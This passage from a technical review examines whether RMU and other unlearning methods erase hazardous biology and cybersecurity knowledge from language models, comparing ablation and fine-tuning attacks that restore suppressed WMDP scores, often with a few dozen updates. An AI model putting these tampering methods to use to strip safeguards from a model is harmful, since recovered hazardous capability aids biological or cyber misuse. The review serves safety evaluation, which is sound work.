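A cosine of 0.8 requires L = c/2, so each token could still have a remainder half as long as the junk vector. Even at 0.95, the remainder would be almost a quarter as long. At layers 20 and 31, the cosines between tokens had fallen to around 0.3, which shows how much the later layers transform their input.

The same reasoning explains why interventions on the output did not help. Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU model the beginning of a correct answer, hoping it would continue, but it still degenerated into nonsense because the edited layers kept adding the vector at every later token.

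### Whether a deeper part remains

Arditi and Chughtai defined the deeper part as whatever their ablation failed to restore, so it depends on the ablation as well as on the model. If an intervention recovers 71% of the lost accuracy, at least that much knowledge survived, but the other 29% may be gone or may still be present in a form the intervention can't recover. For biology in Zephyr-7B, the per-layer results show that it was still present. Ablating a single direction left a gap of about ten points, and ablating directions for three layers closed it.

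A plausible reason is that the disturbance builds up over several layers. The blocks in layers 5 and 6 also write something unusual to the residual stream, which layers 6 and 7 then process. By the output of layer 7, part of the damage has turned into changes that vary from question to question, which no single direction can capture. Removing layer 7's direction there recovered 78% of the loss. Removing each layer's contribution as it enters the residual stream prevents the next layer from distorting it.

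Łucki and colleagues used the original model to find their directions, but it is implausible that this leaked its knowledge into the repaired model. Three directions contain only 12,288 numbers, they are the same for every question, and the model only subtracts along them. At most they could shift a general preference for one letter over another, which would not be enough to distinguish right from wrong answers on hundreds of questions. The directions found without the original model also recovered about two thirds of the loss or more.

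The unlearning may still have a deeper part, even though the ablated model fully recovered on a multiple-choice test. It got nearly the same number of questions right as the original, but not necessarily the same questions. Some neurons may well have lost a useful contribution, as Arditi and Chughtai guessed, without changing the total score, because models often store related facts redundantly. Writing a detailed answer requires more than choosing among four options, and their ablated model's written answer differed from the original's. In cybersecurity, the ablated model scored one point below the original, but that difference of 20 questions out of 1,987 is about the size of the sampling error.

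The distinction between shallow and deep unlearning is useful, but a figure such as "29% deep" shouldn't be read as the amount of knowledge erased. Researchers have reported results from using a direction for each layer on only one model, and its WMDP scores don't clearly show that RMU erased anything.

### A small replication on another model

Almost all of this evidence comes from one run of RMU on one 7-billion-parameter model. *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026) repeats the single-direction experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from a different family. It is a single-author undergraduate thesis project, so it deserves less weight than the work above, but it includes a control.

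RMU had lowered Gemma's biology score from 58.8% to 25.6% and its cybersecurity score from 34.9% to 26.8%. Removing one direction, the average of the biology and cybersecurity junk directions, raised the scores to 50.6% and 32.2%. The note reports that this recovered 74.2% and 65.8% of the lost performance, though its table of raw scores implies slightly more, 75.4% and 66.1%. Removing a random direction at a right angle to the junk direction barely changed the scores, which were then 25.2% and 26.7%.

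The control shows that deleting just any direction doesn't restore the model's lost performance. It is a weak test, however, because a random direction accounts for almost none of an activation's length, so removing it was unlikely to have much effect. In a stricter comparison from the same note, removing a direction estimated from general harmful requests, outside biology and cybersecurity, recovered 26.6% of the biology loss, compared with 74.2% for the shared direction.

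The cybersecurity recovery figure is unreliable because RMU had lowered that score by only eight points, so small changes in accuracy change the percentage a lot. Using the cybersecurity direction alone raised accuracy by a further 1.7 points, which increased the reported recovery from 65.8% to 84.8%.

duahaulaplanh also found that the biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine above 0.8 at many layers, and inferred that RMU relies on a single shared mechanism. The way RMU draws its vectors offers a duller explanation. Two independent draws already have a cosine of about 0.75, so if each domain had its own target, the two junk directions would look alike in any case.

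The note uses a sparse autoencoder to investigate what produces the junk direction. This tool breaks activations down into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. In the original Gemma model, the features most closely associated with the junk direction concerned generic topics such as syntax and programming. In the RMU model, they included words about infectious diseases and medical imaging. This suggests that the model's existing knowledge of a subject determines when RMU adds the junk direction, which would fit RMU's sensitivity to keywords. However, the evidence is based on similarities between vectors, and the labels on such features are often imprecise.

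Removing a single direction from Gemma leaves a quarter to a third of the lost accuracy unrecovered, which the note attributes to a diffuse change in the weights. Removing a single direction from Zephyr-7B left about the same share unrecovered, but removing directions for three layers recovered the rest. Until someone tries this on Gemma, the remaining loss there could come from either a diffuse weight change or directions in other layers.

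### Unlearning or circuit breaking

One of the WMDP paper's authors replied to Arditi and Chughtai and welcomed their results. The author explained that the team had examined only probes and automatic prompt search because the paper focused on models behind an API. The author was no longer certain that RMU should count as an unlearning method, and thought that "circuit breaking", Zou and colleagues' name for their extension of the idea, might be more appropriate.

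The first part of this reply is fair. A customer who sends text to an API and gets text back can't subtract anything from the model's activations, so ablation is no threat to a model served that way. But calling RMU a circuit breaker concedes that it interrupts the model's use of the knowledge without removing it. Li and colleagues had recommended unlearning because it was supposed to leave a jailbreak nothing to extract. If RMU is a circuit breaker, there is still something to extract, and the protection depends on how hard it is to prevent the interruption.

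Arditi replied that he thought of refusal as a classifier in front of an intact capability, and of unlearning and circuit breaking as attempts to interfere with the capability itself. RMU has features of both. It interferes with the computation, since the logit lens does not show an answer being worked out and then withheld. But much like refusal, the interference starts only when the edited layers detect a hazardous subject, and removing it restores the capability. Łucki and colleagues concluded more broadly that existing unlearning methods do not differ from safety training in this respect, because the same kinds of intervention defeat both.

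## Recovery after training on text without the hazardous facts

Anyone with an RMU model's weights can train it further without knowing how RMU works. But further training is harder to interpret than directional ablation as a test of what survived unlearning, because a higher score afterwards might only mean that the model relearned the facts. To avoid this problem, researchers train on text that leaves out the facts they test.

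### When a higher score means the facts survived

The definition of removal that Deeb and Roger gave extends to this case. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, U the weights after unlearning, and T the text for further training. Training computes the new weights from U and T, plus some randomness such as the order of the passages. The new weights therefore can't contain more information about Y than U and T contain together:

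I(new weights; Y) ≤ I(T; Y) + I(U; Y | T)

The first term on the right is the information the text gives about the answer. The second is the information the unlearned weights, U, add for someone who already has the text. Suppose training the model on gardening columns restores its ability to answer whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The columns contain no information about this, so the answer must have come from U. The experiments use hundreds of questions because the model could get a single one right by guessing.

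The first term is rarely exactly zero with real text. A paper on ordinary virology may mention the answer to a WMDP question in passing, or a fact that makes one of the options more likely. The experiments differ mostly in how they keep this term small.

### Ten passages of general biology

Łucki and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B, using 5 to 1,000 passages per run. The passages came from the biology forget set, WMDP's retain set of general biology papers, or Wikitext. Li and colleagues had collected the biology retain set but used Wikitext as the retain set when they trained the RMU model, so the model was never trained to keep its original activations on general biology.

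Training on ten passages from the biology retain set raised the unlearned model's WMDP biology score from 29.9% to 61.6%. The original model scored 64.4%, so the recovery fraction is 0.92. The training used each passage three times, one passage per update, for a total of 30 updates.

Nearly all of the regained answers must have already been in the weights, because the passages were too short to have taught them. The gain of 31.7 points corresponds to about 400 of the 1,273 questions. Each passage had at most 1,024 tokens, so it would have needed to contain about 40 answers, or one every 25 tokens. That is implausible for any text, and especially for papers that Li and colleagues had chosen to represent harmless biology.

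Training on text that does contain hazardous facts can also raise scores by more than those facts explain. Five abstracts from the forget set raised the biology score to 62.4%, and five passages from the cybersecurity forget set raised that score from 27.7% to 41.7%, close to the original model's 42.6%. These are Łucki and colleagues' best results with five passages, so a typical run may do a little worse, but five abstracts can't contain the answers to more than 400 questions.

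With 1,000 passages from the biology retain set, the model recovered fully. This adds less than it seems to, because only three points were still missing after training on ten passages, and a thousand biology papers may well contain some of the answers.

Łucki and colleagues repeated the experiment on their NPO model, trained to make hazardous answers less likely, and their DPO model, trained to refuse. The table gives biology scores and the recovery fractions calculated from them.

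| | Before | 10 retain-set passages | Recovery fraction | 5 forget-set passages | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 0.92 | 62.4 | 0.94 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 0.66 | 47.4 | 0.51 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 57.0 | 0.80 | 57.3 | 0.81 |

RMU was easier to undo than refusal training, as it was with directional ablation. NPO was the hardest to undo, but models trained with it too fully recovered the hazardous knowledge after 1,000 retain-set passages, so NPO may only increase the amount of training needed. General ability hardly declined in any of the models, whose MMLU scores had dropped by less than two points after training on ten retain-set passages.

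### Facts that give no clue to one another

Deeb and Roger collected facts that are independent of each other so that they could train on much more text without teaching the model the answers. Someone who knew all but one of these facts would be no better at guessing the last. They applied unlearning to all of the facts together, then retrained the model on some and tested it on the others. Retraining on one group should make the other accessible again if the method had only suppressed the facts, but could not bring it back if the method had erased them.

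WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions were cut to 785 by dropping every question whose wording resembled another's. The remaining questions were split into five parts of 157. Each run retrained the model on four parts (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth, and results were averaged over two runs with different test parts. The same was done with the years of twentieth-century events and with groups of unrelated MMLU subjects.

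Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B. For the forget set, they had a language model rewrite each question and its answer as plain sentences. They therefore ran RMU on the same facts that were in the test, whereas Li and colleagues had run it only on biology research papers and GitHub passages on hacking. If RMU erases any facts, it should have erased these.

Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88% for every unlearning method they tried, including RMU. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so it looks higher than the fraction of the margin above guessing that was recovered. If the original model scored 65% after retraining, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 57% and recovered about four fifths of that margin. With 314 test questions across the two runs, sampling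 error could shift a score by up to 5.5 points. Deeb and Roger also retrained the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

The retain loss penalises changes that erasing knowledge might require, so researchers tested whether it was limiting RMU. They lowered its weight α step by step from 1,000 to 0 while unlearning the years of historical events. Even when unlearning was so strong that the model scored only 25% on questions it should still have been able to answer, retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned years back to a high level. RMU can evidently damage a model's answers in general without removing the facts.

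This kind of test is useful only if a model that lacks the facts fails it. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, which no model could know beforehand. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the test names after training on the others, so it learned almost nothing about one group of birth years from another. They then taught a model all the birth years, unlearned them with three methods, and retrained it on part of the set.

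With RMU, the recovery rate was again high. It was below 35% for two cruder methods: gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. Even if the original model had answered every question correctly, these models would have answered fewer than 35% correctly, close to the result for the model that never knew the birthdays. Both methods failed on the other datasets, so Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning run are easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

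The birthday experiment also shows how easily a small data error can make such a test misleading. The first version of the dataset accidentally gave a few names two different birth years. With that version, retraining seemed to recover the birthdays after gradient difference and wrong-answer training too. The recovery largely disappeared once the duplicates were removed.

In another check, they built a model that they knew still stored the facts it had been trained to unlearn. They taught it birthdays to 98% accuracy by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the weights that stored the facts unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The unlearning method was gradient difference, but an RMU model is similar in that every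 layer outside the three edited ones keeps its original weights.

A model could store each hidden fact in a different place. Training on some facts would then not recover the others, and the low score would wrongly suggest that the facts had been removed. The method also can't test whether skills such as programming have been removed, because nobody can divide a skill into parts that can't be inferred from one another.

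### Whether training only teaches the question format

Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions both to retrain their models and to test them. An RMU model often responds to such a question with nonsense, so perhaps the retraining merely teaches it to give a proper answer again.

Practice with the question format can explain part of the recovery, but it doesn't show that RMU erases knowledge. Learning to reply with one of four letters would raise a broken model's score only to 25%, the level of random guessing. A higher score requires some way of telling right answers from wrong ones, so if practice with the format is enough to make a model choose correctly, the knowledge was still in the model. Deeb and Roger also give the original model the same practice, so any general benefit raises the score against which they compare the unlearned model.

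The questions contain cues to the correct answers, which is a more serious problem. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP biology, and training that restores the model's normal processing would also restore its use of such cues. A rise from 30% to 46% might therefore involve no hazardous knowledge.

The score of 61.6% after ten passages is well above this level. Even if the model had regained 46% from cues, the remaining 15.6 points would represent about 200 questions. The training could not have taught the cues either, because Łucki and colleagues retrained the RMU model on plain text. They used multiple-choice text for the NPO and DPO models. If practice with the format had driven the recovery, those two models should have gained the most, but they gained less than the RMU model.

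### Public background text and written answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether harmless public information about a subject could bring back hazardous knowledge. They had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background on the things mentioned in 15 WMDP questions, then remove any text that contained an answer.

They measured the results in two ways. The first was the usual multiple-choice test, apparently with biology and cybersecurity pooled, which would explain why the original Zephyr-7B scored only 51.8%. For the second, they removed the options from 70 questions and had GPT-4 grade the model's written answers from 1 to 10.

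| | Multiple choice (%) | Written answers (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8 | 5.92 |
| RMU model | 30.9 | 1.89 |
| After training on background text | 48.1 | 2.24 |
| Same training, after setting the corrupted layer to zero | 40.3 | 4.84 |

Training on the background text recovered 83% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of the lost quality in written answers. Most of the written answers were still a single token repeated over and over. On written answers, RMU's unlearning lasted better than that of rival methods. Similar training raised the written-answer score of a model unlearned with NPO from 1 to 5.08.

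A likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer takes one prediction, while a written answer takes dozens, and each new token about a hazardous subject can set off the disturbance again. A remaining disturbance too weak to change the choice among four letters could still ruin a paragraph. High multiple-choice scores after retraining therefore don't guarantee that the model can explain the subject.

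The last row of the table suggests that the model still had the knowledge needed for written answers. Hu and colleagues set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero, then trained the model on the same background text. The written score rose to 4.84, recovering 73% of what it had lost. Zeroing the layer erased whatever it had stored, so the facts in these answers must have come from other layers or from the training text. The multiple-choice score was lower than when the layer was not zeroed, perhaps because the layer had also held something useful.

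This experiment leaves more doubt than the previous two about how much the text itself contributed to the recovery, because Hu and colleagues built the text around test questions and relied on a language model to filter out the answers. For their other benchmarks, they trained a model that had never known the target facts on the same kind of text and confirmed that it learned nothing useful. They report no such check for WMDP, where it would be hard to do because ordinary language models already know much of the material.

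Different training texts were compared only on a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. That model scored 24.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Training on background text in English raised its score to 47.8%, and similar text in German raised it to 43.8%. After training on gibberish, it scored 25.1%. Further training therefore restores the knowledge only when the text relates to the subject, though the text can be in another language.

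Hu and colleagues explain this by association, with text about one fact reviving others closely tied to it. To demonstrate this in a toy example, they taught a model sequences of first names that contained the pair "Anthony Mark", unlearned the sequences, and then trained the model on the parts that came before "Mark". After the longest training run, the model produced the pair again in every test if it had occurred seven times in the sequences, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once.

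### Ordinary web pages

Association can hardly explain recovery after training on text with no particular topic. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained two RMU models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. One was the Zephyr-7B model that Łucki and colleagues used, and the other was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Doshi and Stickland had unlearned themselves. They also applied RMU to both models with Wikipedia articles on biology as the forget set, and tested those versions on the biology and medicine subjects in MMLU.

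| | Original | After RMU | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, WMDP biology | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Zephyr, WMDP cybersecurity | 42.0 | 10.6 | 41.1 |
| Llama, WMDP biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Llama, WMDP cybersecurity | 46.6 | 6.0 | 46.8 |
| Zephyr, all of biology | 64.6 | 9.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama, all of biology | 69.6 | 13.6 | 69.5 |

The scores after RMU are far below 25% because Doshi and Stickland counted a missing answer as wrong. On WMDP biology, the Zephyr model was right 39.1% of the time when it answered, which implies that it answered only about 37% of the questions. Some of the gain from further training therefore comes from answering more questions. But guessing on every question would give a score of only 25%, and the retrained models ended up within a point or so of the originals in every row but one.

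The exception is the Zephyr model that had unlearned all of biology, which stayed almost five points short. Some of its knowledge may be gone, or it may have needed more training. In most cases, 100 steps were enough for complete recovery. Prompting alone recovered much less. Of the many rewordings and translations that Doshi and Stickland tried on the Zephyr model, the best raised its WMDP biology score to 29.3%.

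A few of the web pages probably touched on biology or hacking, but they are very unlikely to have contained the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. They are even less likely to have restored almost exactly the original score each time, because there is no reason to expect a model learning the subjects from scratch to stop improving at that score.

### Training on one domain restores the other

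In their study of random noise augmentation, Dang and colleagues trained unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 passages from only one of the two forget sets, which cover biology and hacking. Training on either set restored performance on both the biology and cybersecurity questions.

This recovery is clearer evidence that the facts survived than recovery after training on general biology, because code from hacking projects contains no virology. It is also hard to explain by association, because the two subjects share few facts. A simpler explanation is that RMU suppresses both domains in much the same way, so training that stops the suppression for one also stops it for the other.

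There are good reasons to expect some overlap. RMU edits the same three layers for both domains, and its way of drawing random vectors gives two independent targets a cosine of about 0.75. But this overlap in direction would not be enough on its own. Suppose training on hacking passages removed everything the edited layers write along the cybersecurity target. The biology target would lose the part that lies along that direction and keep a length of

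c · √(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.66c

With c = 6.5, this remainder has length 4.3, which could still disturb the later layers substantially. Full recovery would therefore require the domains to share more than a direction. Perhaps the same neurons respond to both kinds of text, or training weakens everything the edited layers add. Nobody has yet distinguished between these possibilities by measuring how much of the biology disturbance remains after training on cybersecurity alone.

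Dang and colleagues think their noise-augmented models recover faster than ordinary unlearned ones because the noise smooths the loss around ordinary text, which makes later training more efficient. If so, the noise helps attackers as well as honest users.

### How unrelated the text really is

Some harmless texts restore less of the hazardous knowledge than others. Dang and colleagues also trained their models on Wikitext, and the models' hazardous knowledge stayed well below its original level, though the noise-augmented versions again regained more. This seems to contradict Łucki and colleagues' claim that training on "unrelated" information reverses unlearning.

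Much of the conflict comes from the word "unrelated". The scores that Łucki and colleagues quote to support their claim come from the biology retain set. That set lacks the hazardous facts, which makes it unrelated in the sense their argument requires, but its vocabulary and subject are very close to those of the forget set. They treat Wikitext separately, as the set that shares the least information with the tested knowledge, and plot its recovery as a separate curve.

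Distance from biology can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary web pages restored nearly everything. Wikitext was also RMU's retain set. The retain loss had kept the model's activations on Wikipedia articles almost unchanged, so the model still predicts such text about as well as before. Further training on Wikitext therefore corrects few errors, and the disturbance rarely occurs on this text. As a result, little in the training pushes the model to remove the disturbance, though the updates may weaken it by accident.

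RMU models react to keywords, so harmless text on general biology, such as a microbiology paper, probably triggers the scrambling often. The model then predicts the next words badly, and training can fix this fastest by teaching it to stop adding the random vector. Training on hacking passages would undo the cybersecurity scrambling in the same way.

Web pages seem to lie in between. Doshi and Stickland measured perplexity on OpenWebText, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, and found 7.90 for the original Zephyr-7B and 8.49 for the RMU version. RMU had therefore made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, perhaps mainly on pages about diseases or software, and training could repair some of that damage.

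The amount of training probably matters too, but it can't explain the conflict by itself. Thirty updates were enough with general biology, and about 100 steps were usually enough with web pages. Steps may also differ in size between studies, because researchers choose different batch sizes and learning rates. The models differ too. Łucki and colleagues and Doshi and Stickland both tested the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released, while Dang and colleagues trained their own.

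To test the explanation above directly, one could train separate copies of the same RMU model on general biology, web pages, Wikitext, and encyclopedia articles from outside the retain set, using the same number of updates for each, and record how often each text triggers the disturbance. If that frequency predicts recovery better than the text's subject does, the explanation is probably right.

The weak recovery on Wikitext shows that one kind of text doesn't bring the facts back quickly, but it is poor evidence that RMU removed them. A developer who tested an unlearned model only by retraining it on Wikitext, the text most readily available after running RMU, would get a misleadingly good result.

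## How quickly training on the hazardous domain restores it

Training on harmless text can only restore hazardous knowledge that RMU left in the weights. Text from the forget set contains hazardous facts, so training on it could restore a model's score even if RMU had removed the knowledge completely. Speed distinguishes the two cases, because a model that only lost access to the knowledge should recover much faster than one that has to learn the subject from scratch.

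The speed of recovery can be measured in updates, amount of text or computing cost, and these measures can rank the same training runs differently. Łucki and colleagues restored most of the biology score with 30 updates of one passage each. A single update averaged over 64 passages would take one thirtieth as many steps but use about twice as much text. An attacker may care most about computing cost, which also depends on the size of the model and how many weights the training adjusts.

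None of these numbers means much without a comparison. The natural one is a model of the same design that never saw the material, trained on the same text:

speed-up = updates the never-taught model needs / updates the unlearned model needs

with both counts taken when the models reach the same score. If an unlearned model took 40 updates and a never-taught one took 4,000, the speed-up would be 100, and most of the knowledge must have survived. A value near 1 would mean that unlearning had left the model no better prepared than ignorance would.

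### The first test

Li and colleagues tested relearning themselves. They unlearned cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, and then fine-tuned it until the training loss stopped falling. The cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that the method does not reduce the risk from open-weight models, and they asked others to work on preventing relearning.

The test measured CUT, the method that RMU replaced, rather than RMU itself. Later versions of the paper kept the result from the first release. It is also unclear which training text restored the score. The first release gives it as the cybersecurity retain set in the experiment description but as the forget set in the figure caption, while the later version gives the forget set in both places. Recovery after training on the retain set would be evidence that the knowledge had survived, whereas the model might have relearned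 some of it from the forget set. Because training ran until the loss levelled off, the test shows the final score but not how quickly the model reached it.

### Eight methods on one model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared RMU with seven other methods under identical conditions. They applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn biology, using 1,600 passages from the WMDP forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikitext. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65.

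Each model then underwent eleven attacks. Five searched for a prompt that would bring out the knowledge, and the other six tampered with the model. Of those six, two disturbed its internal vectors, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. Two of the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, one training an adapter and the other all the weights, and the third trained an adapter on Wikitext. Every attack had to work for all questions at once, so none could succeed by forcing one particular answer.

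The table shows the best version of each method. Accuracy is in percent, and the recovery fraction is for the best tampering attack. The last column is the MT-Bench conversation score out of 10.

| | WMDP biology | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovery fraction | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 64 | 7.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.19 | 54 | 1.2 |
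| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.70 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.84 | 60 | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 | 63 | 7.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.88 | 59 | 7.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.91 | 61 | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.93 | 52 | 1.3 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 1.02 | 59 | 7.6 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during unlearning so that the model learns to withstand interference. PB&J removes directions that matter for the forget set. ELM trains a model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject.

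TAR, the defence from Tamirisa and colleagues, kept the score lowest but left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Among the methods that left the model usable, RMU resisted the training best. This is surprising because RMU was easier to undo than NPO or refusal training in experiments by Łucki and colleagues.

The ranking before any attack is quite different. Che and colleagues scored unlearning by subtracting the loss of general ability from the loss of hazardous accuracy and dividing the result by the original model's margin above guessing, so a perfect method scores 1. Circuit breakers scored 0.96, RMU 0.84, RepNoise 0.78, RMU with latent adversarial training 0.73, and TAR only 0.09. A developer choosing by this score would pick circuit breakers over RMU and get a model that recovers more of its hazardous knowledge.

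RMU's second place may not mean much, because Che and colleagues tuned each method's settings, which trade strength against damage, for a high unlearning score without considering durability. Other tests on the same or closely related Llama models recovered more than 70% of what RMU had suppressed.

### How few updates were enough

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within 16 updates and 128 passages. However, their appendix lists runs of up to 50 updates on 400 passages, and they do not identify which run produced each best score. RMU's rise from 26% to 57% may therefore have taken as many as 50 updates. Even 400 passages is only a quarter of the 1,600 hazardous passages used for unlearning.

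A single weight update, averaged over 64 passages of general biology from the WMDP retain set, raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A 25-point gain is about 320 more correct answers. One averaged update seems unlikely to store hundreds of separate facts, even if the passages had contained them.

Fine-tuning also took little compute. Che and colleagues count 1 to 16 forward and backward passes through the model for a fine-tuning attack, compared with 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes for one of the automatic prompt searches.

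They argue that such tests are useful even for a model behind an API. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of adapter and full-weight training on biology papers matched or beat the best prompt attack, and on 60 it matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might extract. The estimate is very cautious for RMU, where the best prompt attack reached only 34%.

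### Hundreds of updates

Tamirisa and colleagues trained much longer. They applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, then attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways each. They ran each attack for 500 updates with each of three random seeds. The table shows the average accuracy after the attacks.

| | Original | RMU | After 500 updates | Recovery fraction |
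|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 0.86 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 0.91 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 0.75 |

The averages understate what an attacker could achieve, because they include a few attacks that failed. The chemistry result is new, because Li and colleagues had never unlearned that subject. RMU suppressed chemistry knowledge as well as it did knowledge of the other subjects, and training restored it as easily.

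Much of the training text was less hazardous than its label suggests. For biology, 20 of the 26 attacks used only passages that a language model had classified as cellular biology. Two used papers like those in the WMDP forget set, and four used other biology text, either alone or mixed with cellular biology passages. Hazardous facts in the training text therefore probably contributed little to most of the recovery in biology.

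Tamirisa and colleagues measured accuracy after 500 updates, so their averages don't show how early the score returned. But they do give a training curve for LLMU, one of the older methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU. In under 20 updates, the loss on biology text fell to a level that corresponds to recovered accuracy.

By contrast, the biology score of a model trained with TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 updates during training, rose only from 28.1% to 35.2% on average. However, TAR also lowered the score on the MMLU subjects outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%, whereas RMU scored 65.8%. In five longer runs that differed only in the order of the data, the loss stayed high for about 500 updates, which is about where the standard attacks stopped. After that the runs diverged, so the protection was no longer reliable.

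### The same budget for every method

Ataee and Triantafillou gave every unlearned model the same small amount of training. They trained a LoRA adapter on 50 documents from the forget set for five epochs, or about 63 updates at four documents per update. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 69.8% on biology and 44.2% on cybersecurity before unlearning. The last two columns average over both subjects.

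| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Points regained | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4 | 25.9 → 44.1 | 27.4 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 → 68.7 | 25.6 → 44.2 | 30.2 | 0.98 |
| NPO | 52.9 → 69.4 | 27.6 → 42.9 | 15.9 | 0.95 |
| DPO | 64.1 → 69.8 | 39.3 → 45.3 | 5.9 | 1.11 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.6 → 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

By recovery fraction, the share of lost points regained, training on the hazardous domain almost completely undid every method that had lowered the scores without wrecking the model. Ataee and Triantafillou instead compare methods by the number of points regained, which makes DPO look five times as durable as RMU. DPO had few points to regain because it had barely lowered the scores, and training restored all of them.

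Gradient ascent seems to have fully resisted retraining on the hazardous domain, but only because it had destroyed the model, whose accuracy on general subjects was 26.8%. Even a model this damaged can retain knowledge that its accuracy doesn't show. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent also reduced hazardous and general accuracy to about chance, yet the same retraining restored 16.5 points of hazardous accuracy, more than half of what the model had lost.

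Relearning also reversed RMU's side effects. On small samples of ordinary questions from neighbouring subjects, unlearning had lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 77.5% to 60% in biology and from 75% to 50% in computer security. Relearning left general accuracy unchanged and returned both scores to exactly their original values, so the model had also kept the harmless knowledge that RMU seemed to have removed.

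Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for a sign of poor durability that is visible before any attack. For each weight, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss on hazardous text, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight, and calculated how much unlearning had changed these averages. Across eleven methods, models with larger changes tended to regain more points (a rank correlation of 0.65). This may be weak evidence about durability, though, because a method that barely changes the model removes few points, which leaves few to regain.

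### What the choice of target changes

On Zephyr-7B, the same training restored 27.8 points to the RMU model and 26.9 to the Random Steering Vector (RSV) model, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Both had started from nearly the same scores, so the recovery fractions are 0.99 and 0.96. The 0.9-point gap is about the size of the sampling error.

RMU and RSV are nearly equally hard to reverse, which fits the evidence from directional ablation that RMU, like RSV, mostly adds a vector in practice. RSV's target keeps the original activation, while RMU's contains nothing of it, so one might expect RMU to be harder to reverse if it had achieved its target.

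The comparison is weaker evidence about speed. Both models had almost fully recovered by the end, so any difference in speed was no longer visible. A fairer test would stop after five or ten updates, when the scores are still rising. The comparison also rests on one model, because RSV produced no unlearning in the other three that Ataee and Triantafillou tried.

TAR's Random Mapping stage gives each word or word piece its own random vector, so hazardous activations do not all move toward the same point. Tamirisa and colleagues found that their attacks raised the Random Mapping model's biology score from 27.3% to 61.6%, a recovery fraction of 0.79, compared with 0.86 for RMU. Using thousands of random targets instead of one made at most a modest difference.

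### All the weights or an adapter

An adapter can change a layer in only a few directions, and this restriction is tightest at the first update. LoRA starts with the matrix B at zero and A at random values, so the first update changes only B. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix and η is the step size, plain gradient descent changes the weights by

full training: −η·G

adapter: −η·G·Aᵀ·A

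The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies along the rows of A. With 16 random rows of 4,096 entries each, that part has about 0.4% of the gradient's squared length on average. This loss matters less in practice, because training methods rescale their steps and A soon starts to adapt. But it suggests why a single-update test, like the one by Che and colleagues, is better done on all the weights than with an adapter.

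Adapters have been enough to restore hazardous knowledge within a few dozen updates. Łucki and colleagues trained an adapter for 30 updates to repair a released RMU model that had been unlearned by changing its weights directly. The experiments by Ataee and Triantafillou are less informative on this point because they also trained RMU through a rank-16 adapter in the same parts of the network. The attacker's adapter could therefore in principle learn the exact opposite of the unlearning and cancel it.

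Che and colleagues ran four full-weight attacks and four adapter attacks, all training on biology papers, and found that their success varied considerably from model to model. A defence can also work better against one kind of attack than the other. Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR only against full-weight attacks, and its resistance to adapters was uneven, so evaluators should try both. For an attacker facing plain RMU, the adapter's lower memory needs probably matter more than any difference in the final score.

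### Models that never learned the material

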